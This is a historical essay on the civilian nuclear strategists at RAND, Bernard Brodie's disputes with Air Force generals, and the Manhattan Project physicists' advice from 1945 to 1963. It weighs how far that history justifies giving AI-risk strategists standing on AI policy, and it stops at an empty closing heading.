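# The Civilian Founders of Nuclear Strategy at RAND as a Precedent for AI-Risk Strategists

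## The RAND strategists and the argument drawn from them

In the two decades after 1945, a small number of American civilians developed much of the vocabulary that governments still use to discuss nuclear weapons. They were economists, mathematicians, physicists and political scientists. Many worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organization in Santa Monica, California, that began in 1946 as a project of the US Army Air Forces and became an independent nonprofit in 1948. Several later advised presidents or ran parts of the Pentagon.

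Some writers on artificial intelligence now treat this history as a precedent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), for example, appeals to the RAND physicist Herman Kahn in proposing how states should handle AI that far outperforms people. The precedent argument, as this report calls it, is that civilian outsiders made sense of one dangerous new technology, so outsiders worried about AI should have standing on strategy for another. An outsider here is someone who works on strategy without military training or a military career. Standing is a claim to have one's views considered, which is weaker than a claim to deference.

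### Why the Air Force hired civilians

During the Second World War, British and American forces employed scientists on operations research, the use of measurement and mathematics to get more out of existing equipment. Bunk's *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica* reports that civilian scientists proposed stripping the armor from B-29 bombers in the Pacific to make them lighter and faster. After the change, more bombers returned because Japanese defenses could not keep up with them, contrary to the air force doctrine that unprotected planes would be shot down.

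General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, wanted to keep this kind of help in peacetime. Rescher's *Early RAND as a Talent Incubator* explains that senior scientists were eager to return to their own careers, so the Air Force needed a new kind of employer to retain them. Fisher and Walker's *Operations Research and the RAND Corporation* dates the founding contract to December 1945. By March 1946 Project RAND was running as a division of the Douglas Aircraft Company. Hounshell's *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (1997) quotes the contract's purpose, which was to give the Air Force "independent objective analyses." The first report, on how to put a satellite into orbit, came out that May.

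RAND split from Douglas in May 1948 and became a nonprofit. Douglas's managers feared that housing an Air Force adviser would hurt their chances of selling aircraft to the Air Force, and RAND's researchers disliked working inside a manufacturer. The Ford Foundation made an interest-free loan and guaranteed a bank loan, which together supplied $1 million in operating capital, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND*. The Air Force remained RAND's main source of money until 1962.

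RAND had unusual freedom for a body with one dominant client. Its founders intended it to choose its own subjects as far as possible, and it used that freedom. When Congress pressed the Air Force to cut back on consultants in the early 1960s, the Air Force secretary, Eugene Zuckert, tried to tighten control over RAND. RAND's president, Frank Collbohm, replied that the Air Force could either accept RAND's terms or shut it down, and the Air Force gave way.

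Nuclear strategy was also a smaller part of RAND's work than its later fame suggests. Hounshell reports that the missiles, electronics and aircraft departments received 62% of the research budget in the first half of 1949, while social science and economics, where much of the strategic writing later came from, received 17%.

The case for extending wartime methods to the whole of strategy was itself an argument from precedent. John Williams, who headed RAND's Mathematics Department, wrote in 1947 that successes with "small, isolated components" of warfare suggested that scientists could treat the entire subject in the same way. But nobody could test a theory of nuclear war by fighting one, whereas the B-29 analysts could count how many planes returned.

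### Who the strategists were

Bernard Brodie, a political scientist trained at the University of Chicago, had written on naval history and strategy before he turned to the atomic bomb. Schelling (1979), in *A Tribute to Bernard Brodie and (Incidentally) to RAND*, ranked Brodie first "in time and in distinction" among the founders of the field. Brodie later argued that strategy should become a science, but he came to that view after years of studying war.

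Albert Wohlstetter, who led RAND's best-known work on the vulnerability of bombers, earned a master's degree in mathematical and symbolic logic at Columbia in 1937. His wartime work was more practical. According to the Online Archive of California's *Albert J. Wohlstetter Biographical Note*, he was a consultant to the planning committee of the War Production Board, then factory manager and quality control manager at a company that made aircraft products.

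Herman Kahn came out of RAND's physics department. His specialty was Monte Carlo methods, which estimate an answer by running a calculation many times with random inputs. The job gave him access to research on what nuclear explosions do to buildings and people. Thomas Schelling was an economist. In the Texas National Security Review interview *Understanding Schelling's Nuclear Paradigms with Francis J. Gavin*, the historian Francis Gavin describes Schelling's original subject as industrial economics and the organization of markets. Schelling had also been a government economist and a senior staff member at RAND, according to the biographical note to his *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, an article for Air Force readers on why forces must be able to survive attack.

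Charles Hitch, head of the Economics Department, and Alain Enthoven were economists too, and both later joined Robert McNamara's Department of Defense. Hitch was an outsider only in a loose sense. James Digby, a RAND veteran who had been a squadron radar officer, recalls in RAND's *Project AIR FORCE 1946-1996* (1996) that Hitch had been an Oxford don and then "a corporal planning how to destroy the Nazi economy."

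The popular picture of the RAND strategists as clever amateurs from academia is only partly right. Digby also admits that "most of us knew little about formal air strategy," and Edwin Paxson, who ran RAND's first big bombing study, had the library order the works of Sun Tzu, the ancient Chinese writer on war. But the Air Force opened its operations, intelligence and plans to the staff, and from the 1950s it sent young officers to work in their teams. Wohlstetter's group visited bomber bases. The strategists were outside the officer corps but well inside the defense establishment, with security clearances and a client who had asked for their advice.

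People also worked in the new field outside RAND. Schelling's tribute also lists Yale, Princeton, MIT and Harvard, along with several other research centers. Brodie edited *The Absolute Weapon*, one of the field's founding books, in 1946, while at Yale.

### The basic ideas

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the actor's expected loss exceed its expected gain. Suppose a government expects to gain G from an attack and to lose C if the other side retaliates, which it thinks will happen with probability q. Its expected loss exceeds its gain whenever q × C is greater than G. Nuclear weapons make C enormous, so much of the strategists' work concerned q, which depends on whether the retaliating force would survive and whether anyone would dare to use it. Brodie saw how odd this arrangement was, describing a system "always ready to spring while going permanently unused" in a passage that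 appears in Arms Control Wonk's *Brodie's Brain* (2018).

A first strike is the opening nuclear attack of a war, often aimed at destroying the enemy's weapons before they can leave the ground. A second-strike capability is the ability to survive such an attack and retaliate. Deterrence depends on how many weapons would survive a first strike. If a country keeps 100 bombers on ten unprotected airfields, ten accurate bombs could destroy them all. A country with 40 bombers, 30 of which would survive, has a better deterrent.

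Counterforce means aiming nuclear weapons at the enemy's military forces instead of its cities. It offers leaders an alternative to mass killing of civilians, but weapons that can hit missile silos also threaten the other side's ability to retaliate. If both sides fear losing their forces if they wait, each has a reason to fire early even when neither wants a war. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. An essay in War on the Rocks traces the idea partly to earlier RAND work.

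Strategic stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first. RAND's *Our History* defines the related term "crisis stability" as avoiding actions so alarming that the other side might consider using nuclear weapons. The term "strategic stability" is used loosely, and Gavin found that colleagues who named it as the goal of American policy could not readily define it.

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In its simplest games there are two players, and one player's gain is the other's loss. A single nuclear exchange between two hostile powers seemed to match that form closely. RAND's researchers also formalized the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players can lose together. Imagine two rivals, each deciding whether to build a new weapon:

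| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 3 for you, 3 for the rival | 0 for you, 4 for the rival |
| **You build** | 4 for you, 0 for the rival | 1 for you, 1 for the rival |

Each side scores higher by building, getting 4 rather than 3 if its rival refrains and 1 rather than 0 if its rival builds. Both therefore build and score 1, though each would have scored 3 if both had refrained.

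RAND became the leading center for game theory, but it did not produce a theory of nuclear war. Hounshell describes how researchers tried and failed to formalize games with repeated moves, a changing number of players, learning and irrational behavior. Hitch called game theory "quite disappointing" for RAND's purposes. RAND's core work was systems analysis, its method of comparing whole alternative forces or policies by cost and effect under uncertainty.

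### The precedent argument in three forms

Writers who invoke RAND seldom lay out their reasoning in steps. A fair reconstruction is this:

1. After 1945, nuclear weapons raised strategic questions that experience of earlier wars could not settle.
2. Civilian outsiders answered some of those questions well, at times better than the officers responsible for them.
3. They did so partly because they brought methods that military training did not supply.
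4. Advanced AI now raises strategic questions that existing expertise cannot settle.
5. AI-risk strategists, meaning people from the community concerned with catastrophic AI risk who propose national or international strategy, bring knowledge that the responsible officials lack.
6. Therefore AI-risk strategists should have standing on AI strategy.

This weak form of the argument concludes only that outsiders deserve a hearing. It does not require the civilians to have been right most of the time, because hearing outsiders takes little effort, officials remain free to reject what they hear, and a few valuable ideas can make up for many poor ones. The comparison with the present is harder to defend. A skeptic can accept every claim about RAND and still deny that AI-risk strategists know something useful that officials do not.

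A middle form of the argument leaves out the AI-risk community and concludes that a new technology calls for new analytical institutions. This form needs different historical evidence, which has to show that the institution mattered as well as the talent. If Brodie, Schelling and Wohlstetter would have produced the same ideas in university departments, RAND's existence is weak evidence about what to build now.

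In its strong form, the argument is that officials should defer to the outsiders. That would be justified only if the civilians were usually right when they disagreed with the professionals, and if people at the time could tell which civilians to trust. The second condition matters because an official in 1960 who had resolved to defer to the civilian strategists would still have had to choose among them. Kahn believed that a nuclear war was survivable and in some sense winnable, while Brodie, according to *The Science of Strategy*, a chapter comparing RAND's theorists, sought to avoid one by all means.

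### Wallsten's proposal for a new institution

Scott Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, gives the fullest recent statement of the middle form in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (2026). He complains that "AI safety" can mean research on making systems pursue intended goals, tests for dangerous capabilities, ordinary reliability engineering, or the design of rules for AI developers, so summit participants and legislators use the same term for different problems. According to Wallsten, nuclear policy had the same trouble in the late 1940s, until RAND and affiliated researchers spent about fifteen years developing shared concepts such as deterrence and second-strike capability.

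Wallsten's remedy is a freestanding institute of about fourteen resident scholars with a budget of roughly $12 million a year. An endowment of $250 million, perhaps from AI companies, would pay for it, and the donors would have no board seats, no veto and no way to take the money back. The scholars would work away from political capitals, modeling competition between AI developers, assessing whether companies' safety frameworks constrain them, and analyzing governance failures. If the research had not informed any decisions after five years, Wallsten would revise or abandon the design.

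None of this is an argument for the authority of the AI-risk community. AI safety researchers would be one group on the institute's staff, alongside economists, game theorists, computer scientists, scholars of international relations and military strategists. Wallsten says explicitly that the comparison with nuclear strategy is about how people responded to a new problem and does not imply that AI threatens extinction. The institute might even conclude that some risks need no governance.

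Drawing on Alex Abella's history of RAND, Wallsten concedes that its analysts assumed predictable, rational behavior and that this assumption contributed to catastrophic misjudgments, above all in Vietnam. RAND also had great influence without democratic oversight. Its theories were far removed from the accident-prone handling of real weapons, and federal funding and the revolving door with government eroded its model over time. Its concepts suited a contest between two powers. Wallsten also admits that nobody can know whether the same ideas would have emerged without RAND.

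That last admission weakens the argument more than Wallsten allows. The paper says that nuclear strategy emerged primarily from one institute, but Schelling's list of centers and the date of *The Absolute Weapon* both suggest that the field was already forming elsewhere. RAND may have sped up the work and given it access to power. That is a good reason to fund research, but a weaker reason to concentrate it in a single new body.

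Wallsten's proposed institute would also differ from RAND in its access to information. Wallsten argues that it would not need access to companies' AI models or training data, because Schelling and Wohlstetter "did not need enriched uranium to develop deterrence theory." But RAND's work relied heavily on secret information. Digby attributes much of the influence of its recommendations to the detailed technical studies behind them. An institute that relied on public information might be more independent than RAND ever was but, for the same reason, less well informed.

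Wallsten raises some serious objections to the plan. Existing institutions might do the job if someone expanded them, several overlapping bodies might do it better than one, and AI may be too diffuse a problem for any strategic framework. The paper responds by comparing the $12 million a year wasted if the institute proves unnecessary with the much larger loss if the world needs the concepts and lacks them. But if the institute shaped policy and its ideas were bad, the damage could far exceed $12 million a year. RAND's part in Vietnam is an example, by Wallsten's own account.

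### The same history as a warning

Others, including Gavin, draw the opposite lesson from the same people. Gavin credits Schelling with gathering physicists, economists, historians and political scientists to work on a very hard problem. But in the Texas National Security Review interview he also argues that Schelling and many colleagues, though not Brodie, thought the weapons so overwhelming that they forgot about politics, and that they relied on a simplified history of how earlier wars began. His main example is a memo that reached President Kennedy during the Berlin crisis of 1961, in which Schelling recommended that any use of nuclear weapons be meant to signal resolve. Gavin imagines Kennedy finding the advice "really nuts."

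On this reading, the civilians' expertise in one field gave them unearned confidence in another. Hounshell attributes RAND's authority to the power of numbers and technical analysis, and to how much the Air Force and the country had staked on such institutions, neither of which amounts to a record of being right. The political scientist Philip Green made a sharper version of the charge in 1966. According to *The Science of Strategy*, he argued that Kahn's "calculations" were merely assigned values, which made guesses look like measurements.

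The warning is a strong reason not to defer to strategists but a much weaker reason not to listen to them, since officials can reject bad advice, as Kennedy could in 1961. It is stronger if officials tended to accept such advice. RAND's analysts helped persuade the Air Force to protect its bombers, and most historians credit them for it. But RAND research, with the same air of technical authority, also helped promote the "missile gap," the false belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles.

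## Bernard Brodie's case for civilian strategy and the officers' objections

Bernard Brodie was a 35-year-old naval theorist at Yale when the United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6, 1945. Within days, according to *Brodie and the Bomb* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2013), he put sea power aside to work on the new weapon. That autumn he wrote "The Atomic Bomb and American Security," a paper for the Yale Institute of International Studies, and he expanded it into two chapters of *The Absolute Weapon*, which he edited the following year. *The Well Read Wonk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012) rates the book as the most prescient early forecast about atomic power. The book is a useful test of the precedent argument because Brodie made specific predictions and disagreed openly with named generals and admirals.

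### Why averting war became the main purpose

In 1945 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, called it "a weapon for aggressors." A surprise attack could apparently destroy a country's cities before it had mobilized. According to Zellen's *Bernard Brodie and the Bomb* (2015), Brodie answered in the Yale paper that Oppenheimer had assumed the attacker need not fear retaliation. If the victim could still strike back, the attacker would gain little from destroying its enemy's cities a few hours or days before losing its own.

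Brodie (1946) argued in *Implications for Military Policy*, his second chapter, that retaliation did not have to be certain to deter an attack. A good chance of it would be enough, or merely the attacker's belief in one. If a government would lose fifty times as much from the destruction of its cities as it hoped to gain by attacking, any probability of retaliation above 2% should deter it. Until then, Brodie wrote, the military's chief purpose had been to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

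The conclusion depended on the victim's ability to hit back. Brodie therefore wanted the United States to hide its bombs and their carriers on many widely separated reservations, underground where possible. The force would have its own communications, and its commander would have the authority to retaliate even if the attack had killed the country's leaders. Brodie did not expect the bomb to abolish war, because he thought a future Hitler might use the general horror of it for blackmail, taking one weak neighbor after another until the great powers found themselves fighting anyway.

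Brodie was much less impressed by proposals to break up American cities, which some planners priced at $300 billion. One bomb could largely destroy a city three miles square. If the government rebuilt it as a strip nine miles long and one mile wide, an attacker would need three bombs, but the extra two would cost almost nothing compared with moving the city.

Brodie credited the economist Jacob Viner with the point that surprise might matter less than people assumed. Outsiders disagreed among themselves. Zellen recounts the hostility of those who believed that only world government could control the bomb, including Robert Hutchins, president of the University of Chicago, who reviewed the book critically in the *New York Times*.

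### Arguments with officers

Brodie was careful about when to contradict the military. He wrote in a February 1946 draft of *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946) that "no layman can with equanimity differ from the military in their own field." But officers' forecasts often depended on assumptions about history, industry or cost, which he thought a civilian could judge just as well.

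Fleet Admiral Chester Nimitz, for example, had reassured the public that there had always been a countermeasure to every weapon. Brodie thought this was bad history and irrelevant in any case. On August 28, 1944, one of the best days for London's defenses, they shot down 97 of the 101 German flying bombs that approached England. London could absorb the four that got through, but it could not have absorbed four atomic bombs.

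General Arnold, the air commander behind RAND's founding, argued that atomic bombs cost so much that nearly every one had to reach its target, which required air superiority. Brodie examined the cost rather than the air tactics, in a chapter reprinted in *Strategic Studies* (Mahnken and Maiolo 2008). The bomb project had spent about $2 billion. If it had produced twenty bombs by August 1945, each had cost $100 million. But over three-quarters of the money had gone into plants that would keep producing, and Oppenheimer expected the unit cost to fall to around $1 million, less than the price of two B-17 bombers. At that price, 5,000 bombs would cost $5 billion, and a country that owned them and needed 500 to wreck its enemy's industry could lose nine out of ten on the way. Fighter defenses good enough to win an ordinary air war would therefore not protect cities from atomic attack.

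Arnold's report also assumed that the Air Force would expand after a war began, as it had in 1941. Brodie called this kind of planning "pre-atomic thinking." A country that lost its cities in the first days would have to fight with the weapons and trained people it already had.

Brodie made the stronger case in these exchanges, and at least one senior officer received his arguments. The February draft is marked "Property of General D.D. Eisenhower," who was then the Army's chief of staff.

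### Which forecasts held

Brodie expected other countries to be able to produce bombs in quantity within five to ten years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, suggested in December 1945 that the bomb was a problem for Americans' grandchildren. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Brodie deserves credit for his forecast, although almost all the project's scientists also disagreed with Groves. He was also right that no defense would reliably protect cities from a large attack. He suggested that a fleet armed with atomic bombs could hide at sea and deter an aggressor from there, an idea that anticipated the missile submarines of the 1960s.

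His worst mistakes concerned the bomb itself. Brodie considered uranium ore abundant but expected bombs to stay scarce for at least fifteen or twenty years, so he thought an attacker would save them for cities. By 1960 the United States had about 18,000. He also believed the bomb would stay heavy, because it needed a massive casing to hold the explosive together while the reaction spread. By the early 1960s the US Army had a nuclear warhead that weighed about 50 pounds. He thought rockets would probably continue to have less range than aircraft, and that finishing a nuclear war would still require an invasion.

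Some of this came from Brodie's position as an outsider. He noted that the bomb's weight was secret, and he relied heavily on the government's published account of the project. But he also cited the chemist Harold Urey's view that 10,000 bombs were achievable, which should have made him less confident that bombs would be scarce.

These errors weaken Brodie's account of a nuclear war more than his case for deterrence, since more bombs make retaliation easier. With thousands of bombs, planners no longer had to choose between cities and airfields. They could aim at the other side's nuclear forces, in which case a lead in numbers might matter more than Brodie had allowed.

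### "Strategy as a Science"

In "Strategy as a Science," published in the journal *World Politics* in 1949, Brodie argued that officers learned strategy as a short list of maxims. One Canadian list defined "economy of effort" as a balanced use of forces and a judicious use of resources to achieve an effective concentration at the decisive time and place. Nobody could disagree with that, but it gave a commander no way to tell which use of forces was balanced or which place was decisive.

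Brodie proposed economics as a model for strategy. Both fields deal with getting the most from limited resources, and economists had developed starting points as commonplace as strategy's into tools for comparing choices. He borrowed the concept of marginal utility, the value of one more unit of something, to define a balanced force as one in which the last addition to each part is worth about the same. If another $100 million would let bombers destroy ten more targets in a war, or carrier aircraft fifteen more, the money should go to carriers until their advantage disappears.

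In April 1949 the defense secretary canceled a large aircraft carrier that the Air Force saw as a threat to its control of strategic bombing. The Air Force had argued that carriers were vulnerable, and the Navy had replied that it had lost no large ones in the last three years of the war. Brodie pointed out that every weapon is vulnerable, and that the useful question was what a carrier could do for its cost that additional bombers could not. Research into that question would cost less than a single B-36 bomber.

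Brodie's wartime examples were harsher. Before Pearl Harbor, the Navy stopped adding antiaircraft guns to its battleships once they covered each quarter of the ship, although another gun would have been worth more than much of what was on deck. At Leyte Gulf in 1944, Admiral William Halsey followed the maxim against dividing the fleet and took ninety ships to pursue sixteen weaker ones, leaving other urgent tasks undone.

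Brodie picked out these blunders with hindsight, and they are better evidence that officers sometimes reasoned badly than that economics would have saved them. He conceded that planners who undervalued each gun would have reached the same wrong answer with better theory. Measuring marginal utility in war would be "anything but easy," he wrote, and he doubted that game theory could be applied directly to strategy. He also admitted that civilian leaders had, on the whole, ignored the maxim about concentrating force more often than soldiers had.

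Brodie's article proposed educating officers as its main remedy, although it is often remembered as a case for civilian strategists. He wanted to turn the war colleges, whose courses lasted ten months at most, into real graduate schools with second and third years for selected students. He also gave civilians a large role, and thought economists had at least as much to offer as military specialists in choosing targets for strategic bombing. Still, on this evidence he was arguing for a method and for institutions to teach it, which is closer to the middle form of the precedent argument than to a claim for outsiders as such.

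Mahnken and Maiolo credit the article with setting the agenda for early nuclear strategy, including its preoccupation with game theory and systems analysis. They add that Brodie later saw that this preoccupation had led strategists to neglect the politics and society around a war. By 1971 he was publicly criticizing his own field for its part in the Vietnam War.

### The Air Force target list

In 1950 General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, brought Brodie in to review the targets that the service intended to bomb in a war with the Soviet Union. Brodie later recalled that the planners expected the bombing to make the Soviet Union collapse but had not worked out how. He suggested sparing Soviet cities at first, because the United States could bargain with the threat to destroy them only while they were still standing.

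The assignment ended in 1951, and Brodie moved to RAND. The Air Force's leaders had heard him out and given him access to its secrets, but they went on planning for one massive blow.

### White and LeMay

The best-known attack on the civilians came from General Thomas White, who had retired as Air Force chief of staff in 1961. In "Strategy and the Defense Intellectuals," a 1963 article for the *Saturday Evening Post*, White said he was deeply apprehensive about the "pipe-smoking, tree-full-of-owls" type of expert then arriving in Washington. He doubted that these confident young professors and mathematicians were worldly enough to stand up to the Soviet Union.

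White was an unlikely person to feel contempt for book learning. *General Thomas Dresser White* (Winklepleck, 2015) describes a linguist who spent about half of his prewar career abroad, in countries including China and Russia, and who did not get his first command until late in the Second World War. A profile in Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Just What the Air Force Needed* (1961), called him a "soldier-scholar." White, who had lived among the Russians, complained that the civilians did not know the adversary. Brodie's own later worry about politics was similar.

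General Curtis LeMay, who succeeded White, had much more combat experience. In *America Is in Danger* (1968) he complained that pundits had invaded the military profession and were proposing strategies without experience in the field. He added that they went unchallenged because serving officers could not join the public debate. This second complaint has some force, because if civilians could publish and officers could not, the published record will make the civilians look more thoughtful than they were. But officers had other ways to be heard, and LeMay himself had spent four years as chief of staff.

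Brodie agreed with much of the officers' criticism. In *Strategy as an Art and a Science* (Brodie, 1998), a reprint of a 1959 text, he told an audience at the Naval War College that it was "effrontery" for a civilian to lecture them on strategy. In an earlier paper, *Scientific Progress and Political Science* (Brodie, 1956), he gave civilian officials the "booby prize" for being more naive about soldiers' problems than soldiers were about theirs. But contrary to LeMay, he concluded that more scholars should study military questions, because civilians make the final decisions about war and their ignorance is therefore especially dangerous.

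### Had anyone fought a nuclear war?

The civilians' most famous reply is attributed to the RAND economist Alain Enthoven. During an argument about nuclear plans, Enthoven supposedly told a general that he had fought just as many nuclear wars as the general had. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells the story in *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), about two decades after the event, so it is best treated as an anecdote.

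The argument itself has a firmer source in Brodie's "Strategy as a Science," where he wrote that "we certainly have no experience today with the mass use of atomic bombs." He gave other reasons to distrust experience. A decision may turn out well only because the enemy made a worse one, and the lessons of a war are rarely obvious even to people who fought in it.

The reply is slightly unfair if taken literally, because a few American officers had directed atomic attacks. Winklepleck notes that General Carl Spaatz oversaw the dropping of the bombs on Japan, and that General Nathan Twining commanded the Twentieth Air Force at the time. But Japan could not retaliate with atomic weapons. An officer's career offered little direct evidence on the questions that mattered most for deterrence, such as whether a government would risk its cities or how leaders would behave after the first exchange.

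But a nuclear war would also have been a military operation, and officers knew a great deal about running one. Crews had to find their targets, tankers had to meet bombers, and orders had to get through. After LeMay took over Strategic Air Command, the nuclear bomber force, he tested it with a mock attack on Dayton, Ohio, in January 1949. By his account, not one aircraft completed the mission as planned. Nobody could have deduced this failure from the theory of deterrence, but it bore directly on whether American retaliation would work.

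Brodie's own arguments depended on knowledge from campaigns that officers had fought. He based his claim that determined attackers would get through strong defenses on the fighting off Okinawa, where Japanese pilots sank or damaged at least 253 American warships while losing more than 4,000 planes. He also knew from such campaigns that conventional bombing was worthwhile only if roughly nine planes in ten returned from each raid.

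Enthoven's reply is therefore a good answer to a general who claims authority over every nuclear question because he has commanded bombers, but it doesn't show that an economist's judgment is better. Brodie acknowledged this problem in 1956, writing that on the largest policy questions a scholar's opinion rests partly on intuition and the scholar cannot satisfactorily prove it correct. The official who hears the opinion also has to rely on intuition to judge whether the scholar is any good.

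## The atomic physicists as strategists, 1945–1963

Unlike Brodie and his military critics, the scientists of the wartime Manhattan Project had built the atomic bomb, and many felt responsible for what governments did with it. Of all the people in this history, they most resemble the AI researchers who now write about strategy. Their advice usually combined a technical judgment that few others could have made with a political judgment on which they had no obvious advantage.

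### The Franck Report

In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, urged the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. They proposed demonstrating it first to observers from many countries, in a desert or on a barren island.

Franck's group argued on technical grounds that secrecy would not preserve the American lead for long. Scientists elsewhere knew the basic physics, and the group thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the head start. It also argued, on political grounds, that only an international agreement could prevent an arms race and that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed to reach one.

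The advice failed, partly because other physicists disagreed with it. That month, a panel of four scientists, including Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, reported that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use." The panel also told the government that scientists had no special competence in the political and military problems the bomb raised.

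Franck's group predicted the timing of a Soviet bomb much better than General Groves did, as the first Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima. Nobody can check the political half of the group's advice in the same way, but Stalin already knew about the American project from spies, so a demonstration probably would not have earned much trust.

### International control

Some scientists had pressed for international control of atomic energy before the bomb existed. According to The Nuclear World's *Scientists and Politicians*, the physicist Leo Szilard spent a day in March 1944 discussing the idea with Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research. Afterward Bush and the chemist James Conant proposed control policies to President Roosevelt.

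The most detailed plan was the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, had appointed a group of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency. Oppenheimer was the group's only physicist and supplied much of its reasoning.

Uranium mines and processing plants can supply either power stations or bombs, so inspectors visiting a national plant would have to work out what its owners intended. The consultants therefore proposed that an international authority own all the mines and dangerous plants. Any national uranium mine would then be a violation, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. If a government seized the ones on its territory, its rivals would have time to respond before it could build bombs.

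This was an ingenious answer to the inspection problem, although the consultants were too hopeful about "denaturing" nuclear fuel to make it useless for weapons. The political difficulty was much greater, because the United States would keep its bombs during the transition while the Soviet Union would have to open its territory and give up its own program. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, added punishments for violators that no country could veto. The Soviet government wanted the United States to give up its bombs first, and by the end of the year the plan had failed. Baruch's additions made agreement harder, but Stalin had already made a Soviet bomb an urgent priority and would probably have refused the original version too.

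*Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski 2009) reprints a 1968 letter in which Albert Wohlstetter described how the physicists changed their position on defense. In 1945 they had held, almost unanimously, that there was no defense against atomic bombs and that the choice was "one world or none." After the Baruch Plan failed, most of them gradually dropped this position. Edward Teller turned to hydrogen bombs, while Bush, Oppenheimer and others looked for ways to defend cities and fight on battlefields. Technology was changing too, but the timing suggests that hopes for world government had influenced a judgment about defense that seemed purely technical.

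### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet test of August 1949, Teller and others pressed for an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than the bombs dropped on Japan. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, for advice. In October the eight members present unanimously recommended against a crash program.

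They estimated that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the United States should never build one, because it might become a weapon of genocide and because restraint would set an example. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon evil, but they tied American restraint to a proposal that other countries make the same pledge. The majority also argued that existing atomic bombs would be an adequate reply if the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb first. Their knowledge of bomb design was little help in making that judgment about deterrence.

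President Truman ordered work to continue in January 1950. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951, and the United States tested a device of about ten megatons in November 1952. The committee's technical estimate was sound. Its hope that other countries would follow an American example of restraint looks weaker, because Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin's government would have treated an American halt as a trick or a sign of stupidity.

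Oppenheimer dropped his own opposition after the new design appeared. He testified at his 1954 security hearing that the design was so "technically sweet" that nobody could argue against it. The charges against him included his advice on the hydrogen bomb, and he lost his security clearance. *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* (1962), an Air & Space Forces Magazine article by a historian at Strategic Air Command, traces a lasting split among American scientists to these events.

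### Von Neumann and preventive war

Equally able scientists could disagree widely about nuclear strategy. John von Neumann was one of the century's great mathematicians, a founder of game theory and a RAND consultant, and he had worked on the design of the Nagasaki bomb. Around 1950 he favored attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a large arsenal. *Life* magazine's 1957 obituary attributes to him the remark "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?"

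The reasoning can be reconstructed by supposing that a war now would do harm N, a later war would do harm L, and the chance of a later war is p. Attacking now does less expected harm only if p × L is greater than N. If war is certain and the enemy is building more bombs every year, attacking at once does less harm than waiting. If the chance of a later war is one in ten, that war would have to be more than ten times as harmful to justify starting one now.

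Von Neumann could not derive the value of p from mathematics or bomb design. He based it on his view of Soviet intentions, which was as much a political opinion as Franck's faith in international agreement. If the United States had followed his advice, it would have killed a very large number of people to prevent the war he expected, which never came, although one peaceful outcome can't prove that the risk was low.

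### The Geneva experts and the test ban

In July 1958, scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and six of their allies met in Geneva to decide whether a network of instruments could detect secret nuclear tests. Their governments hoped that answering this technical question would make a political agreement easier.

By late August the experts had agreed on a system of 160 to 170 monitoring stations on land and about ten ships. They judged that it could detect and identify explosions down to about five kilotons, roughly a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The hardest task was telling a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and for that they relied heavily on one 1.7-kiloton American underground test from the year before.

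American tests that October produced weaker signals than the experts had expected, and government scientists raised the estimated threshold to about twenty kilotons. Then Albert Latter, a RAND physicist, showed that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. In theory this could weaken the signal about three-hundredfold, making a twenty-kiloton test look like one of less than a tenth of a kiloton.

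Scientists accepted Latter's physics but disagreed about what to do. Hans Bethe, who had taken part in the Geneva talks, argued in *The Atlantic* in August 1960 that the Soviet negotiators were sincere, asking whether the Soviet government would go to the trouble of negotiating a treaty only to violate it the next day. Teller replied that nobody could police or enforce a complete ban, so American security would depend on Soviet honesty. Air & Space Forces Magazine treats both positions as political judgments that their supporters presented as science, and quotes eight scientists who dismissed Teller's views as "madness" and "arrant nonsense."

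Bethe had claimed that the Soviet Union would not sign a treaty and then cheat in secret. He looked naive when it ended an informal pause in testing in September 1961, but it did so openly, which did not contradict his claim.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 avoided the dispute by banning tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where countries could detect violations fairly well with their own instruments. Underground tests could continue. In *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, Bridger treats the treaty as the culmination of elite physicists' efforts to secure stronger arms control after Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957.

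The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty was the scientists' greatest success. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout, and after years of technical argument, negotiators knew which tests they could ban without relying on trust. But it didn't stop the arms race, since the United States and the Soviet Union went on to conduct many underground tests. The scientists also didn't achieve the treaty alone. In a 1985 review for The New York Review of Books, Solly Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, gave much of the credit to Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister during the negotiations.

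### Schilling and Wohlstetter on scientific advice

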